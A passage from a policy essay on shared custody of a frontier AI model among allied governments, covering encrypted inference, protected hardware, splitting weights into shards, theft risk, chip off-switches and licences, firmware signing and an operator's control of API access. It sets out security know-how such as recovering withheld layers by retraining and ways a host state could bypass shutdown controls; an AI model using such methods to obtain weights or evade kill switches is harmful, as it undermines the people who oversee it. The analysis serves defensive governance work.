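Both methods work, but they are extremely slow. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 62 systems and projected how the leading approaches would perform on larger models. The table gives the time to produce one token.

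| Approach (system) | 7 to 13 billion parameters, published | 70 billion, projected | 405 billion, projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two parties and a dealer (SIGMA) | 23 to 38 seconds | 2 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Three parties (PUMA) | 3 minutes | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| Two parties, partly homomorphic (BumbleBee) | 14 minutes | 2.3 hours | 13 hours |
| Homomorphic, one query at a time (NEXUS) | 28 minutes | 4 hours | 23 hours |

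An unprotected 70-billion-parameter model produces a token in tens of milliseconds, so protection makes it between a thousand and a hundred thousand times slower. With three parties, a 500-token answer would take more than nine days. If capacity fell by the same factor, a project with a million H100-equivalents could do at best as much inference as a thousand normally do.

The fastest approach requires a dealer to send both parties single-use keys before each query. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the keys for one query come to about 1.4 terabytes and take some 20 minutes to send over a fast local network, ten times as long as the calculation. *FuseFSS* (2026) reduced the size of these keys by about a quarter on a much smaller model, BERT-large, but a single query of 128 tokens still used 37 gigabytes of them. The dealer would also be a new chokepoint, because the parties couldn't run queries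 without the keys, and a dealer who secretly worked with one of the parties could undo the protection.

Homomorphic encryption is improving quickly. In September 2026, Fan, Chen and colleagues presented Themis, an open-source system that took 366 seconds to process a 128-token input with an 8-billion-parameter model on one H100. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight, for a model and input of the same size. These times cover only processing the prompt, not generating a response.

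The published times are also for a different problem, because most of this research protects a customer's prompt from the company that runs the model. Fan and colleagues state that the server holds the weights unencrypted and that they do not try to protect the weights. A joint project would need to encrypt the weights as well. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) explains that multiplying two encrypted numbers takes substantially more computation than multiplying an encrypted number by a plain one, so the published times are too low for a joint project. Sharing out the weights also adds overhead to multiparty computation, according to Das and colleagues.

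These systems also have not grown with the models. *SoK* (Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, 2026) counts 20 homomorphic frameworks that have run language models from start to finish, none of them on a model with more than 8 billion parameters. For the field as a whole, Das and colleagues find that the size of the largest conventionally protected model has stayed at 13 billion parameters since 2024, while public models have passed a trillion.

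The security assumptions fit a joint project badly too. Most systems are designed for "semi-honest" parties, who may be curious but follow the protocol. Protecting against parties who cheat takes considerably more computing. Multiparty systems often also depend on the parties not secretly pooling their shares. Members of a joint project want protection in case one of them breaks the rules, and allied governments might well pool their shares. Even if the methods became a hundred times faster, running a frontier model this way would cost at least ten times as much as running it normally. For now, the methods suit small, rare calculations.

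### Protected hardware

A less demanding approach is to let the chip decrypt the weights but prevent anyone from looking inside it. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor whose contents even the machine's administrators cannot read. Before it receives a secret, it goes through attestation, a hardware-backed check that shows an outsider which software it is running. Each member could keep its share of the key on a server at home and release it only to chips that had passed this check. The whole model would then run, but only inside the protected area.

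Running a model on protected hardware reduces throughput only slightly. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) measured a loss of 4 to 8% on Nvidia's H100 chips, and less with larger inputs and batches. They call protected hardware the only practical way to secure language-model inference at present. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites similar benchmarks, with overheads below 7%. The overhead may be higher for a model that fills many chips. When Chrapek and colleagues spread a model over two Intel processors, it rose to between 12 and 24%, partly because the processors had to encrypt everything they sent each other.

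Someone with physical possession of the machine can defeat some of the protections on the weights. Protected hardware was mainly designed to guard cloud customers against the cloud company's administrators. A host state has more time and money than those administrators, and it lawfully controls the building. Experiments in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) suggest that even a partial leak of the weights makes an equivalent model cheaper to train, although full extraction gets harder as models grow.

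Protected hardware also depends on American companies. Nvidia, Intel and AMD make the main versions, and attestation relies on the manufacturer to vouch for its own chips. In principle, the US government could press a manufacturer to vouch for a machine that leaked the weights. Members outside the United States could not easily detect this, and they have no comparable hardware of their own. Protected hardware would therefore be a strong defence against thieves and dishonest employees, and one any project could afford, but it would be much weaker against the host state most likely to take over.

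### Splitting the model itself

Members could also divide the model and give each a different piece. *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) proposed this as a way for several parties to govern a model together. The paper put the overhead of a single multiplication at more than 24-fold for multiparty computation and 1,000-fold for homomorphic encryption, and ruled out both for training large networks. Those figures are now outdated, but the main advantage of splitting is still that every party computes at normal speed.

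Two parties can divide a model's weights so that neither can run or train the model without the other. A neural network consists of layers, each of which processes the output of the one before. Suppose Alice holds the first layer and Bob holds the rest. Alice runs the input through her layer and sends the result to Bob, who finishes the calculation. In training, Bob also sends back the corrections for Alice's layer.

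No mathematical proof protects Alice here, because Bob can fill the gap with random numbers and train until the model works again. Martic and colleagues called this "model completion", and measured how hard it is with a simple ratio:

hardness = compute needed to complete the model ÷ compute originally needed to reach the same performance

Both figures refer to the same level of performance, and the completer uses the fastest retraining method available. A ratio of 1 means the stolen part is worthless, because starting from nothing would be as fast. A ratio near 0 means the missing part protects almost nothing. The team calculated the ratio for full recovery and for partial recovery, such as 50, 80 or 90% of the original improvement over an untrained model.

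To estimate it, they trained two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet50, and three agents that learned to play video games or move around a simulated 3D world. They then reset one part of each network, usually a single layer, to random values and retrained, assuming that the attacker had everything else, including all the training data. They tried up to four retraining methods, and the best was usually to retrain the whole network from the mixture of old and random values.

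Full recovery took about 40% as much training as the original model in many settings. Partial recovery often took much less, especially for ResNet50, whose "skip connections" let information bypass layers. Modern language models also have skip connections, so splitting them may protect them less. The game-playing agents were harder to complete than the classifiers, apparently because a damaged agent plays badly and so collects poor experience to learn from. Retraining was much easier with access to the trained agent's old experience, which members who had trained a model together would presumably have kept.

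The number of missing weights had little effect on how hard it was to complete AlexNet. Versions that differed about tenfold in size were equally hard, and which layer was missing mattered more. A project therefore can't assume that withholding a larger piece gives proportionally more protection.

Martic and colleagues acknowledge that the 40% is an upper bound on the difficulty, because somebody may find a faster method. Their networks were also tiny by present standards. In 2026, Das and colleagues reported severe attacks on related schemes that split or shuffle a model without real cryptography, and some of the attacks recovered weights.

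### Weights that keep changing

Simple splitting has another weakness when many participants come and go. Someone could rejoin under different names, get a different piece each time, and end up with the whole model. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2025) describes how to prevent this by changing the pieces so often that pieces collected at different times no longer fit together.

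A toy model with two stages shows how this works. The first stage multiplies its input by 6 and the second by 20, so the model multiplies by 120. The participants agree on a random number, say 2. The first weight is multiplied by this number and the second is divided by it, which gives 12 and 10, so the model still multiplies by 120. If the next random number is 5, these weights become 60 and 2. Someone who copied the first stage before this change and the second stage after it would have 12 and 2, which multiply to 24 instead of 120, so the copies would not work together. In a real model, the random numbers are large matrices, and the participants discard them after use.

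The team tested this on two language models, with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. After 10,000 changes, the models predicted text as well as before. A change every 30 seconds added about 3% to the 1-billion-parameter model's response time and 10% to its memory use. In separate tests, three versions of the older GPT-2 model trained normally with the changes switched on, though training took 1.6% longer.

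The researchers then tested an attack by stitching together pieces of the larger model from different times. The result performed no better than random weights, and retraining it to a fixed standard took at least 60% of the text needed to train such a model from scratch. They ran all of this as a simulation on single machines, so how the method would perform between countries is still unknown.

The method was designed for large groups of volunteers, and its security depends on each attacker having a very small share of the machines. A host state in a joint project would have a large share. For a model with ten stages and three copies of each, distributed at random, the formula in the paper's appendix gives an attacker with 1% of the machines about one chance in 40,000 of collecting a matching set over a million changes. A state that hosts half of the machines would have a 98% chance of doing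 so within any three consecutive changes. The formula assumes that machines move around. If they all stayed where they were, the state would still have a 26% chance of holding every stage from the start, or a 99% chance with ten copies of each.

The compute needed for retraining would not deter such a state either. Long and colleagues consider even a tenth of the original compute to be beyond most attackers, which is a reasonable assumption when the attackers are volunteers. But suppose a joint project used a million H100-equivalents for a 60-day training run, and half of them were in the United States. Repeating 60% of the work on that half would take 72 days. If the US government added another million from American companies, the same work would take 24 days.

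The project could assign stages deliberately instead of by lottery, so that American sites never hold more than the first five. But if the United States then left, the other members would have only the last five. Unless the project duplicates stages carefully, protecting against a member that takes the model conflicts with protecting against a member that leaves.

If a member leaves a joint project, the others might use the changing weights to protect themselves. They could change their pieces once or twice, so that the pieces the departing member took would no longer match any it stole later. This is about as close as anyone has come to recalling a copy. But Long and colleagues warn that if nobody has the full weights, nobody can inspect them for safety or disable them. Members might also want to examine the whole model to check that it isn't loyal to any single country, which MacAskill's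 draft treaty would forbid.

### Four members, six shards

Suppose the United States, Britain, Germany and Japan divide a model's layers into six groups, called shards, one for each pair of countries. Both countries in a pair keep a copy of their shard.

| Shard | Who has it | Who lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States, Britain | Germany, Japan |
| 2 | United States, Germany | Britain, Japan |
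| 3 | United States, Japan | Britain, Germany |
| 4 | Britain, Germany | United States, Japan |
| 5 | Britain, Japan | United States, Germany |
| 6 | Germany, Japan | United States, Britain |

Each of the four members has three of the six shards, or half the model. If any one member leaves, the other three still have all six shards and can run the model. Any two members together have only five, because the sixth is held only by the other two. If the project splits two against two, neither side can run the model without a shard from the other.

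The pattern comes from replicated secret sharing, a standard tool of multiparty computation that *Privacy-Preserving Inference for Quantized BERT Models* (2025) uses with three parties. In true secret sharing, the pieces are random numbers that reveal nothing about the secret to someone who lacks one of them. But here the pieces are working layers, so two members know five sixths of the model. The members accept this weaker protection so that the model can run at ordinary speed.

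Even at ordinary speed, data takes time to cross borders. The American machines could run shards 1 to 3, the British 4 and 5, and the German 6, so each token would need three crossings. At 50 milliseconds per crossing, one user would get at most six or seven tokens a second, though the sites could serve many users at once. If the United States left, the remaining three countries would need five crossings per token, and the limit would fall to four tokens a second. Long and colleagues mention an existing system that ran a 70-billion-parameter model on scattered machines at six tokens a second. That is about as fast as people read, but slow for an AI agent writing a long program.

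Two members could replace the missing shard in weeks or months, depending on how many chips they have. Martic and colleagues found that full recovery took 40% of the original training compute. If, as before, the last training run took 60 days on a million H100-equivalents, with half of them in the United States and a sixth in each of the other countries, the United States and Britain together would need 36 days, and Germany and Japan together would need 72. Adding American companies' own chips could shorten the first figure to about two weeks.

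Those times are probably too long, since two members might settle for a slightly worse model. Research on shrinking language models by deleting layers gives some idea of what they would face. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model that lost two of its sixteen blocks of layers kept 43% of its ability to follow instructions but none of its ability to call other software. A missing shard would therefore do severe damage at first. But the standard remedy, called healing, is only a short training run on a modest amount of data. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) describes such runs on a model that had lost between a quarter and three quarters of its layers. Performance peaked within ten passes through each test's training data and then declined.

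*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) finds that relearning a certain type of component throughout a model takes at least fifty times as much compute as an ordinary fine-tuning run. Those components make up more than a sixth of the model, so the figure may overstate the compute needed to relearn one shard. Recovery also took less compute with text similar to what the provider had used, which outsiders usually lack but project members would have. If one fine-tuning run took a thousandth of the compute used in the original training, fifty would take 5%, which is not negligible. The United States and Britain could finish that much training in four or five days, and Germany and Japan in nine.

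Two members would have another advantage over the attackers in most of these experiments. Because they would run the shards on either side of the gap, they could have recorded the missing shard's inputs and outputs, and could train a replacement on those records. Martic and colleagues name access to such records as a question for further research. The two members might also learn from the model's answers while they could still use it. A missing shard would probably delay two determined members by days or weeks rather than stop them, though that could be enough time for the other two to respond.

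The choice of layers in each shard might lengthen the delay. Martic and colleagues expected that a model missing a few weights from every layer would be easy to restore, so shards should consist of whole layers. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026) reports that a single fitted calculation can compensate for much of the damage from removing a run of neighbouring layers. Shards made of scattered layers may therefore be harder to patch than blocks of neighbouring layers, though they would require more border crossings.

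The scheme also gets weaker as membership grows. For any six of nine founders to be able to run the model, but no five, the project would need to split the weights into 126 shards and give each shard to four founders. Any five founders would then lack only one shard, less than 1% of the weights. Martic and colleagues found that the size of the missing part hardly matters, which is somewhat reassuring, but I would be surprised if a gap that small delayed five governments for long.

 

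Splitting a key avoids this problem, because five founders who pool their shares of a six-of-nine key learn nothing about it. But the key protects a running model only while the hardware stays secure, and if that security fails, the host gets all the weights at once. Splitting the layers guarantees that the host lacks some of the weights, even if only briefly. A project could use both methods, so that a host that broke into its own machines would get only three of six shards.

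### More custodians, more thieves

The main objection to wide custody is theft. MacAskill himself lists this risk as a drawback of an international project, since more participants could make information security harder. A spy can steal the weights from whichever custodian is least careful. Urenco lost its centrifuge designs through a subcontractor in one of its three partner countries.

How much the risk grows depends on what each custodian holds. Suppose, for illustration, that a thief has an independent 5% chance of breaking into each custodian in a given year.

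| Arrangement | What the thief must break into | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| One full copy | That site | 5% |
| Full copies with four members | Any one of four | 19% |
| Full copies with nine members | Any one of nine | 37% |
| Six shards among four members | Any three, for the whole model | 0.05% |
| Key split six of nine, weights always encrypted | Any six | About 1 in 900,000 |

Spreading full copies across members is much more dangerous than keeping a single copy, while spreading shares is much safer. With six shards, however, a thief who breaks into two members gets five sixths of the model, and the chance of that or worse is 1.4%. Break-ins are also not independent, because members would probably use the same software and some of the same contractors, so one flaw could open several sites. The last two rows therefore understate the risk, perhaps by a lot.

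The last row also applies only to weights in storage. Once the members decrypt the model to run it, the thief can steal the weights without the key from a data centre where the model is running. The number of those sites then matters more than the number of key holders. A project could give all nine founders a share of the key and still run the complete model at only two or three well-guarded sites. The members hosting those sites would be in the best position to take the model.

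Theft and capture by a member also do different kinds of harm. Theft by a capable rival would destroy the temporary monopoly that MacAskill wants the project to have so that it can slow down at dangerous moments without being overtaken. Sole custody would give one country control of the result, which he also wants to prevent. The serious threat of theft comes from a few states, because a thief without a large number of chips could make little use of a frontier model. A host state that captures the model already has the chips, staff and electricity to run it.

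This favours splitting the key widely, running the newest model at few sites, and using protected hardware at all of them. Members that fear being shut out could receive full copies of older models. Once the project had a better model, its previous one would be less valuable to a thief, but a member that lost access to the new model could run the old one on its own machines the same day. Before sharing an older model, the project would have to be sure it was safe to spread, because it could never recall the copies.

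## Off-switches held by several members

Under MacAskill's plan for Forethought, the leaders of all nine founding members would have access to off-switches as a safeguard against an American takeover. These switches could stop a model that is already running, which a split key cannot do.

The plan leaves open whether one leader could use a switch alone. MacAskill specifies that decrypting the weights requires six of the nine founders, but he gives no number for the switches, and his draft treaty does not mention them. The draft lists enforcement of the project's agreements among the major decisions, which cannot pass without American votes. If shutting down a seized data centre counted as enforcement, the United States could veto it. The treaty would therefore have to exempt the switches from the voting rules and set a separate threshold for them.

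### Cutting power or withholding permission

The simplest off-switches are a remote-controlled circuit breaker and a device that cuts the site's network connection. Both can work within seconds, but they are on the host's territory, so a government that had taken over a data centre in Texas could bypass the breaker or block the line carrying the other founders' command. Cutting the network also leaves the chips running, so people in the building could keep using them.

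Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that someone has shielded and disconnected. In his design, chips stop by default and need regular permission to continue, like a train that brakes unless the driver keeps pressing a pedal:

1. A small circuit on the chip, called a security block, generates a long random number that it will almost certainly never repeat.
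2. The chip's owner sends this number to an authorizer, who signs it with a secret key and returns it as a licence. (These licences have nothing to do with the ones governments issue for chip exports.)
3. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuitry. If the signature is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. At zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data.

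An old licence does not work because it was issued for a different random number. Each chip would have thousands of blocks, and an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits beside them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would occupy about 0.5% of an H100's area.

In a joint project, the members would act together as the authorizer. They could split the signing key, as they would the key to the weights, so that a licence is valid only if enough of them sign it. They would have to agree again at every renewal, so they could withdraw consent while the model was running.

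How fast the switch works depends on how long each licence lasts. Petrie suggests a period of days, so that chips keep running if the connection fails. But a host that seized the site just after a renewal could use the chips until the licence ran out. If the United States seized half of the chips with 60 days of training left, it would need 120 days to finish alone, and a one-week licence would cover about 6% of that work. The switch therefore protects well during training but much less well once the model is finished, because a finished model could do a great deal in a week. Each licence also allows a certain number of operations rather than days, so a host could save up operations beforehand by running the chips slowly, unless the design capped how many it could save.

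The allowance resets to zero whenever a chip loses power. If a host cut the electricity as a show of force, it would need the other members' signatures to start the chips again.

### What exists and what is only designed

Petrie designed this switch but did not build it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a broader system called flexHEG, in which a "guarantee processor" monitors an AI chip's activity and can block work that breaks agreed rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run. A secure enclosure around the hardware reveals tampering or, in a stricter version, permanently disables the chip when someone breaks in. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes making the whole system open source, which would let governments that distrust each other look for hidden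 controls.

Little of this exists as hardware. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use from outside. They also think new firmware, the low-level code that operates a device, could make existing chips request permission from a manufacturer or regulator to keep running. That would be the quickest way to get a licence system, but someone with physical access could defeat it more easily.

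The full version would take much longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the hardware to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in frontier work. If manufacturers started now, the transition would finish between mid-2030 and late 2034. The report's target was 2027. A joint project could move faster by equipping only its own data centres, but it would still have to wait for the first suitable chips or attach separate devices to existing ones.

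Nobody knows how well the finished hardware would resist an attack by a government. Petrie mainly considers an attack by a secret private effort with about a billion dollars. He treats a state openly attacking chips in its possession as a more ambitious case, but it is the main case for a joint project.

### Who signs the firmware

The key that signs the chips' firmware may be more powerful than the licence key. Many devices have a feature called Secure Boot, which accepts only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. Suppose the treaty splits the licence key among nine founders, but Nvidia alone signs the firmware that checks the licences. If the US government made Nvidia sign a version that skipped the check, the chips in Texas would run without anybody's permission. Another update could stop the chips in Germany and Japan. It is unclear whether existing American law allows such orders,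 but the other founders could hardly rely on a court to refuse them.

Petrie's security blocks avoid this problem because the check is part of the circuitry, which no update can change. But an American company would probably design that circuitry, and it could include a hidden way around the check. Petrie's remedy is to audit the design, then take apart a sample of finished chips and compare them with it. If someone had altered one chip in ten, a random sample of 30 would include an altered chip 96% of the time, and a government planning to take over a whole site would have to alter far more than that. Noticing a small change among a chip's 80 billion transistors is much harder than getting an altered chip into the sample. The members should at least choose the samples themselves, from machines already installed in the United States. Belfield suggests similar inspections to check chips' security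 features for tampering.

Building the public key into the chip also makes it permanent. If a member left, the others could divide the matching secret key again among themselves, but the old shares would still work if enough of their holders had kept them. Petrie recommends different keys for different batches of chips, which would limit the harm from a stolen key.

Petrie and Aarne propose that a chip accept a firmware update only if enough parties, chosen in advance, have approved it. Nvidia could then write the firmware, but the founders would have to sign it too. This would delay urgent security fixes. The founders would also need to guard against one another, because an update could change the rules for approving later updates. If six signatures were enough for any update, six founders could approve one that removed the other three from the list of signatories. Changes to that list should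 therefore require more signatures than ordinary fixes do, and the flexHEG design allows this.

### Location checks and Nvidia's objection

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes that authorities have to know where AI hardware is before they can inspect it or shut it down. The US Congress is now considering compulsory location checks on chips, though the aim is to stop people smuggling them to China.

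One way to check a chip's location is to time a signal from a trusted server to the chip and back. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most 100 kilometres away. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best and cannot show who is using a chip. A well-resourced adversary might also fake a chip's location.

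Remote shutdown has met more resistance. In the summer of 2025, China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over reports that its chips had location tracking and could be shut down remotely (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Nvidia replied in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, that its chips have no kill switches and should not have them. It argued that a built-in switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers could exploit, and cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption device that gave the government a way to read messages and in which researchers found fundamental flaws. It also compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. But Nvidia accepts optional software that the chip's owner controls.

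Since then, Nvidia has changed its position on tracking chips much more than on shutting them down remotely. In December 2025 it launched software that tracks chips' location, but repeated that there was no kill switch (Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025)). Three months later, its industry association called the tracking rules in the proposed Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia staff privately told him the company could comply (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)).

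On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia has not given a start date, and the announcement does not include remote shutdown.

The Chip Security Act is close to passing but is not yet law. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century (Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The version that a House committee approved in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips abroad. The mechanism would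 have to show whether someone has diverted a chip, but it would not have to be able to turn the chip off, and periodic on-site audits could be enough.

These checks would give a joint project's members unequal information. The bill covers chips in foreign countries, Nvidia's rule covers companies outside the United States, and the records go to American auditors. Washington could confirm that the project's chips in Germany were still in place, but Germany could not do the same for the chips in Texas. Location data would not reveal a takeover in Texas anyway, because the chips would not have to move. The other founders would need their own inspectors there.

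Nvidia's objection to kill switches is weaker for a joint project than for ordinary customers. The members would have agreed to the switch as owners of the chips, and no single outsider would hold the key. But the point about permanent flaws still applies, because a mistake in the circuitry would be in every chip of that model, and an attacker who found it might be able to stop them all. Petrie proposes putting several different kinds of security block in each chip to address this, although more kinds also mean more circuitry to check.

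### How many members should it take?

If a licence needs signatures from *k* of the nine founders, any 10 − *k* founders can stop the chips by refusing to sign. Under a six-signature rule, like the one for decrypting the weights, any four founders could do this. One founder could do it alone only if every licence needed all nine signatures.

Making the switch easy to use protects against a takeover but also makes misuse more likely. Suppose each of the nine founders has a 2% chance per year of misusing the switch, perhaps to win a trade dispute, and the founders act independently. The chance that none of them misuses it in a given year is 0.98<sup>9</sup>, or 83.4%. If one founder can act alone, the yearly chance of a stoppage from misuse is 16.6%. If two have to act, misuse by exactly one founder no longer causes a stoppage. The chance of that in a given year is 9 × 0.02 × 0.98<sup>8</sup>,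 or 15.3%, which leaves a risk of about 1.3%.

To compare this with the protection gained, suppose the United States takes over the American sites and each of the other eight founders, under pressure to sign, has an even chance of refusing.

| Signatures a licence needs | Refusals that stop the chips | Yearly chance of a stoppage through misuse | Chance of enough refusals in a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
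| 9 | 1 | 17% | 99.6% |
| 8 | 2 | 1.3% | 96% |
| 7 | 3 | 0.06% | 86% |
| 6 | 4 | 0.002% | 64% |

On these assumptions, requiring two refusals is the best compromise. Requiring a second founder to refuse prevents more than nine tenths of the misuse and lowers the chance of stopping a takeover by less than four percentage points. Using the decryption threshold of four would give the United States a better than one in three chance of keeping the chips running. If each of the other governments had only a 25% chance of refusing, the chance of stopping a takeover would fall to 63% with two refusals required and 11% with four.

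The weakest assumption is that governments decide independently. Germany and the Netherlands might well share a grievance and refuse together, so the risk of misuse could be well above 1.3%. Fear of American retaliation could also affect all eight founders at once. However, the calculation overstates the risk in one respect, because it counts any two misuses in the same year, even if they happen months apart and would never combine to stop anything.

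Requiring all nine signatures also creates a serious risk of permanent shutdown. If one founder lost its share of the key and had no backup, nobody could issue another licence, and every chip with that key would stop working. A hacker could cause the same damage by destroying a share and its backups. If the rule required only eight signatures, the project could survive the loss of one share.

A switch that one founder could use alone would also be a chokepoint. If that founder refused to sign, the harm would begin within days, the others would have no substitute for its signature, and a small founder would lose little. If a one-gigawatt site earns nearly $2 billion a month, a week's stoppage costs about $450 million. A founder with less than 2% of the equity would bear less than 2% of that loss and could demand a larger share of the model's output in return for signing.

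As a compromise, any founder could be allowed to stop the chips for three days, at most once a year, with a second founder's agreement required to extend the stoppage. If each of nine founders carried a 2% annual risk of doing this, there would be an average of 0.18 stoppages a year, or about half a day of lost work. A founder that saw a takeover beginning could still act at once and would have three days to persuade another. To enforce the limit, the chips would need a clock that the host could not change. Accurate timekeeping is one of Petrie and Aarne's design requirements.

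The United States would also hold a share of the key and could use it against sites in other countries. If two refusals were enough to stop the chips, it would need only one ally to stop those in Germany. Separate keys for each country's sites would allow different thresholds, such as two refusals for American sites and four for the rest. The United States might object to the unequal terms, but it has far more compute of its own to fall back on.

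### After someone copies the weights

An off-switch stops the machines that have it but does not affect copies of the weights on other machines. Transferring two terabytes of weights at 100 gigabits per second would take less than three minutes, while a licence might last for days. The American government could then run the model on chips that belong to American companies and have no such switch. If the project had 500,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, they would be about 4% of the roughly 12 million there, so the other founders could shut down all of the project's American sites and hardly slow the copied model.

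They might even hurt themselves more. If the same key controlled every site, refusing to sign would also stop the chips in Germany and Japan, and could leave the United States as the only member still running the model. Giving each site its own key would prevent this.

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) similarly notes that companies trying to stop AI that escapes human control can turn off individual servers, but powerful systems run across many. To stop a copied model, the founders would need switches in American companies' chips as well. Older chips without switches would remain usable for years, and Washington would have to let foreign governments shut down much of the American AI industry. It might consider this only as part of a wider agreement that gave it similar power over chips elsewhere, including in China.

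An off-switch on the project's own chips would be more useful against a host that wanted the computers rather than the model. If the Defense Department used a priority order to take 400,000 of the project's chips for military work, the other founders could refuse to renew the chips' licences, and the chips would soon stop working.

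## Access to the running model

An off-switch stops the chips at a site, so nobody can use the model there. The operator, the company or agency that runs the servers, can instead keep the model running and deny access to one member. If members use the model through an API, sending requests to computers they do not control, it can do this within minutes, without touching any chips or copies of the weights. The operator can also see what every member asks.

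### What the operator controls

Every request goes through the operator's software before it reaches the model. That software checks which account sent the request and from which country, compares the account's recent use with its limit, puts the request in a queue and sends it to one version of the model. It usually records the request and the answer. The operator can change the settings at each step.

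| Setting | How the operator could use it against a member | How the member might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Suspend a ministry's account | Immediately |
| Regions | Refuse connections from one country | Immediately |
| Rate limits | Allow fewer requests per minute | By comparing limits with other members |
| Priority | Serve other members first in a shortage | By comparing waiting times |
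| Version | Supply an older or smaller model | By testing the answers |
| Logs | Read the member's requests | Perhaps never |

Priority matters most in a crisis, when everybody wants the model at once. Suppose the project has 500,000 H100-equivalents for inference, of which American users normally need 240,000 and the other members 160,000. A large cyberattack then doubles everyone's needs, to 480,000 and 320,000. If the operator divided the capacity in proportion to need, each member would get about 63% of what it needed. If it served American requests first, the other members would share the remaining 20,000, about 6% of what they needed. The operator would not have cut anyone off and could truthfully blame heavy demand.

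Members can test whether they are getting a cheaper, weaker version of the model. If the proper version solves 80% of a set of difficult problems and the weaker one solves 70%, a member that sent about 155 such problems would detect the switch nine times out of ten, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. An operator that recognised the test could use the proper version for those problems alone, so members should mix them with ordinary work and keep changing them. Attestation, which checks what software is running on protected hardware, could also confirm the version if members trusted the chip's manufacturer.

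The operator also has to interpret the rules on permitted uses. In the Hudson Institute report *Who Governs the Machine?*, Fried points out that it is unclear what counts as a weapon or an offensive use of AI, and that deciding this takes legal and political judgement. If the treaty prohibited cyberattacks, somebody would have to decide whether a Dutch agency probing a hostile server was attacking or defending. In practice that would be the operator, since its filters would block the request long before any board met.

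### What the logs reveal

Logs give the operator what Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, the ability to watch what passes through a hub. A government's requests to an AI model could reveal much more than the bank messages that the US Treasury searched at SWIFT, which contain names and amounts. A request might include a draft negotiating position and the minister's doubts about it. If Japan's defence ministry asked the model to look for security flaws in the ministry's software, the operator's logs would contain a list of ways to break into it.

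Operators have good reasons to keep logs. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it required 30-day retention of customers' data to study attempts to get around the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) acknowledges that this policy hurts the company with its customers. A joint project would want logs for the same purpose, and to catch members who broke the rules. But if the operator were American, a US warrant under the CLOUD Act could force it to hand over the logs, even if they were stored in Frankfurt. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, expects that the United States could gain "unprecedented insight" if its frontier models pulled far ahead of openly released ones.

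Members could hide the contents of their requests by encrypting them and letting only protected hardware decrypt them. A host state might still break into the hardware, and encryption would not hide the number and timing of requests from the operator. If South Korea's foreign ministry sent ten times its usual number of requests on a Sunday night, the operator would know that something had happened.

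Hiding the contents would also stop the operator from looking for misuse. As a compromise, the project could run automatic checks inside the protected hardware and send only suspicious requests to a panel drawn from several members, rather than to the operator. Members would have to accept that the panel would sometimes read innocent requests. If a ministry sent a million requests a month and the checks wrongly flagged one in ten thousand, the panel would read 100 innocent requests from that ministry each month.

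### Eighteen days in June

In June 2026, European institutions lost access to Claude Mythos 5, an American model, ten days after gaining it. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had restricted an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to selected users in April. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey recount that on 2 June Anthropic opened its Project Glasswing to Europe and gave Mythos 5 to organisations including NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, so they could find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers did. A week later, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards to block its most dangerous cyber abilities.

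At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive from the US Commerce Department to bar all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including its own employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not require a general shutdown. But Anthropic could not check every user's nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's less powerful models kept working.

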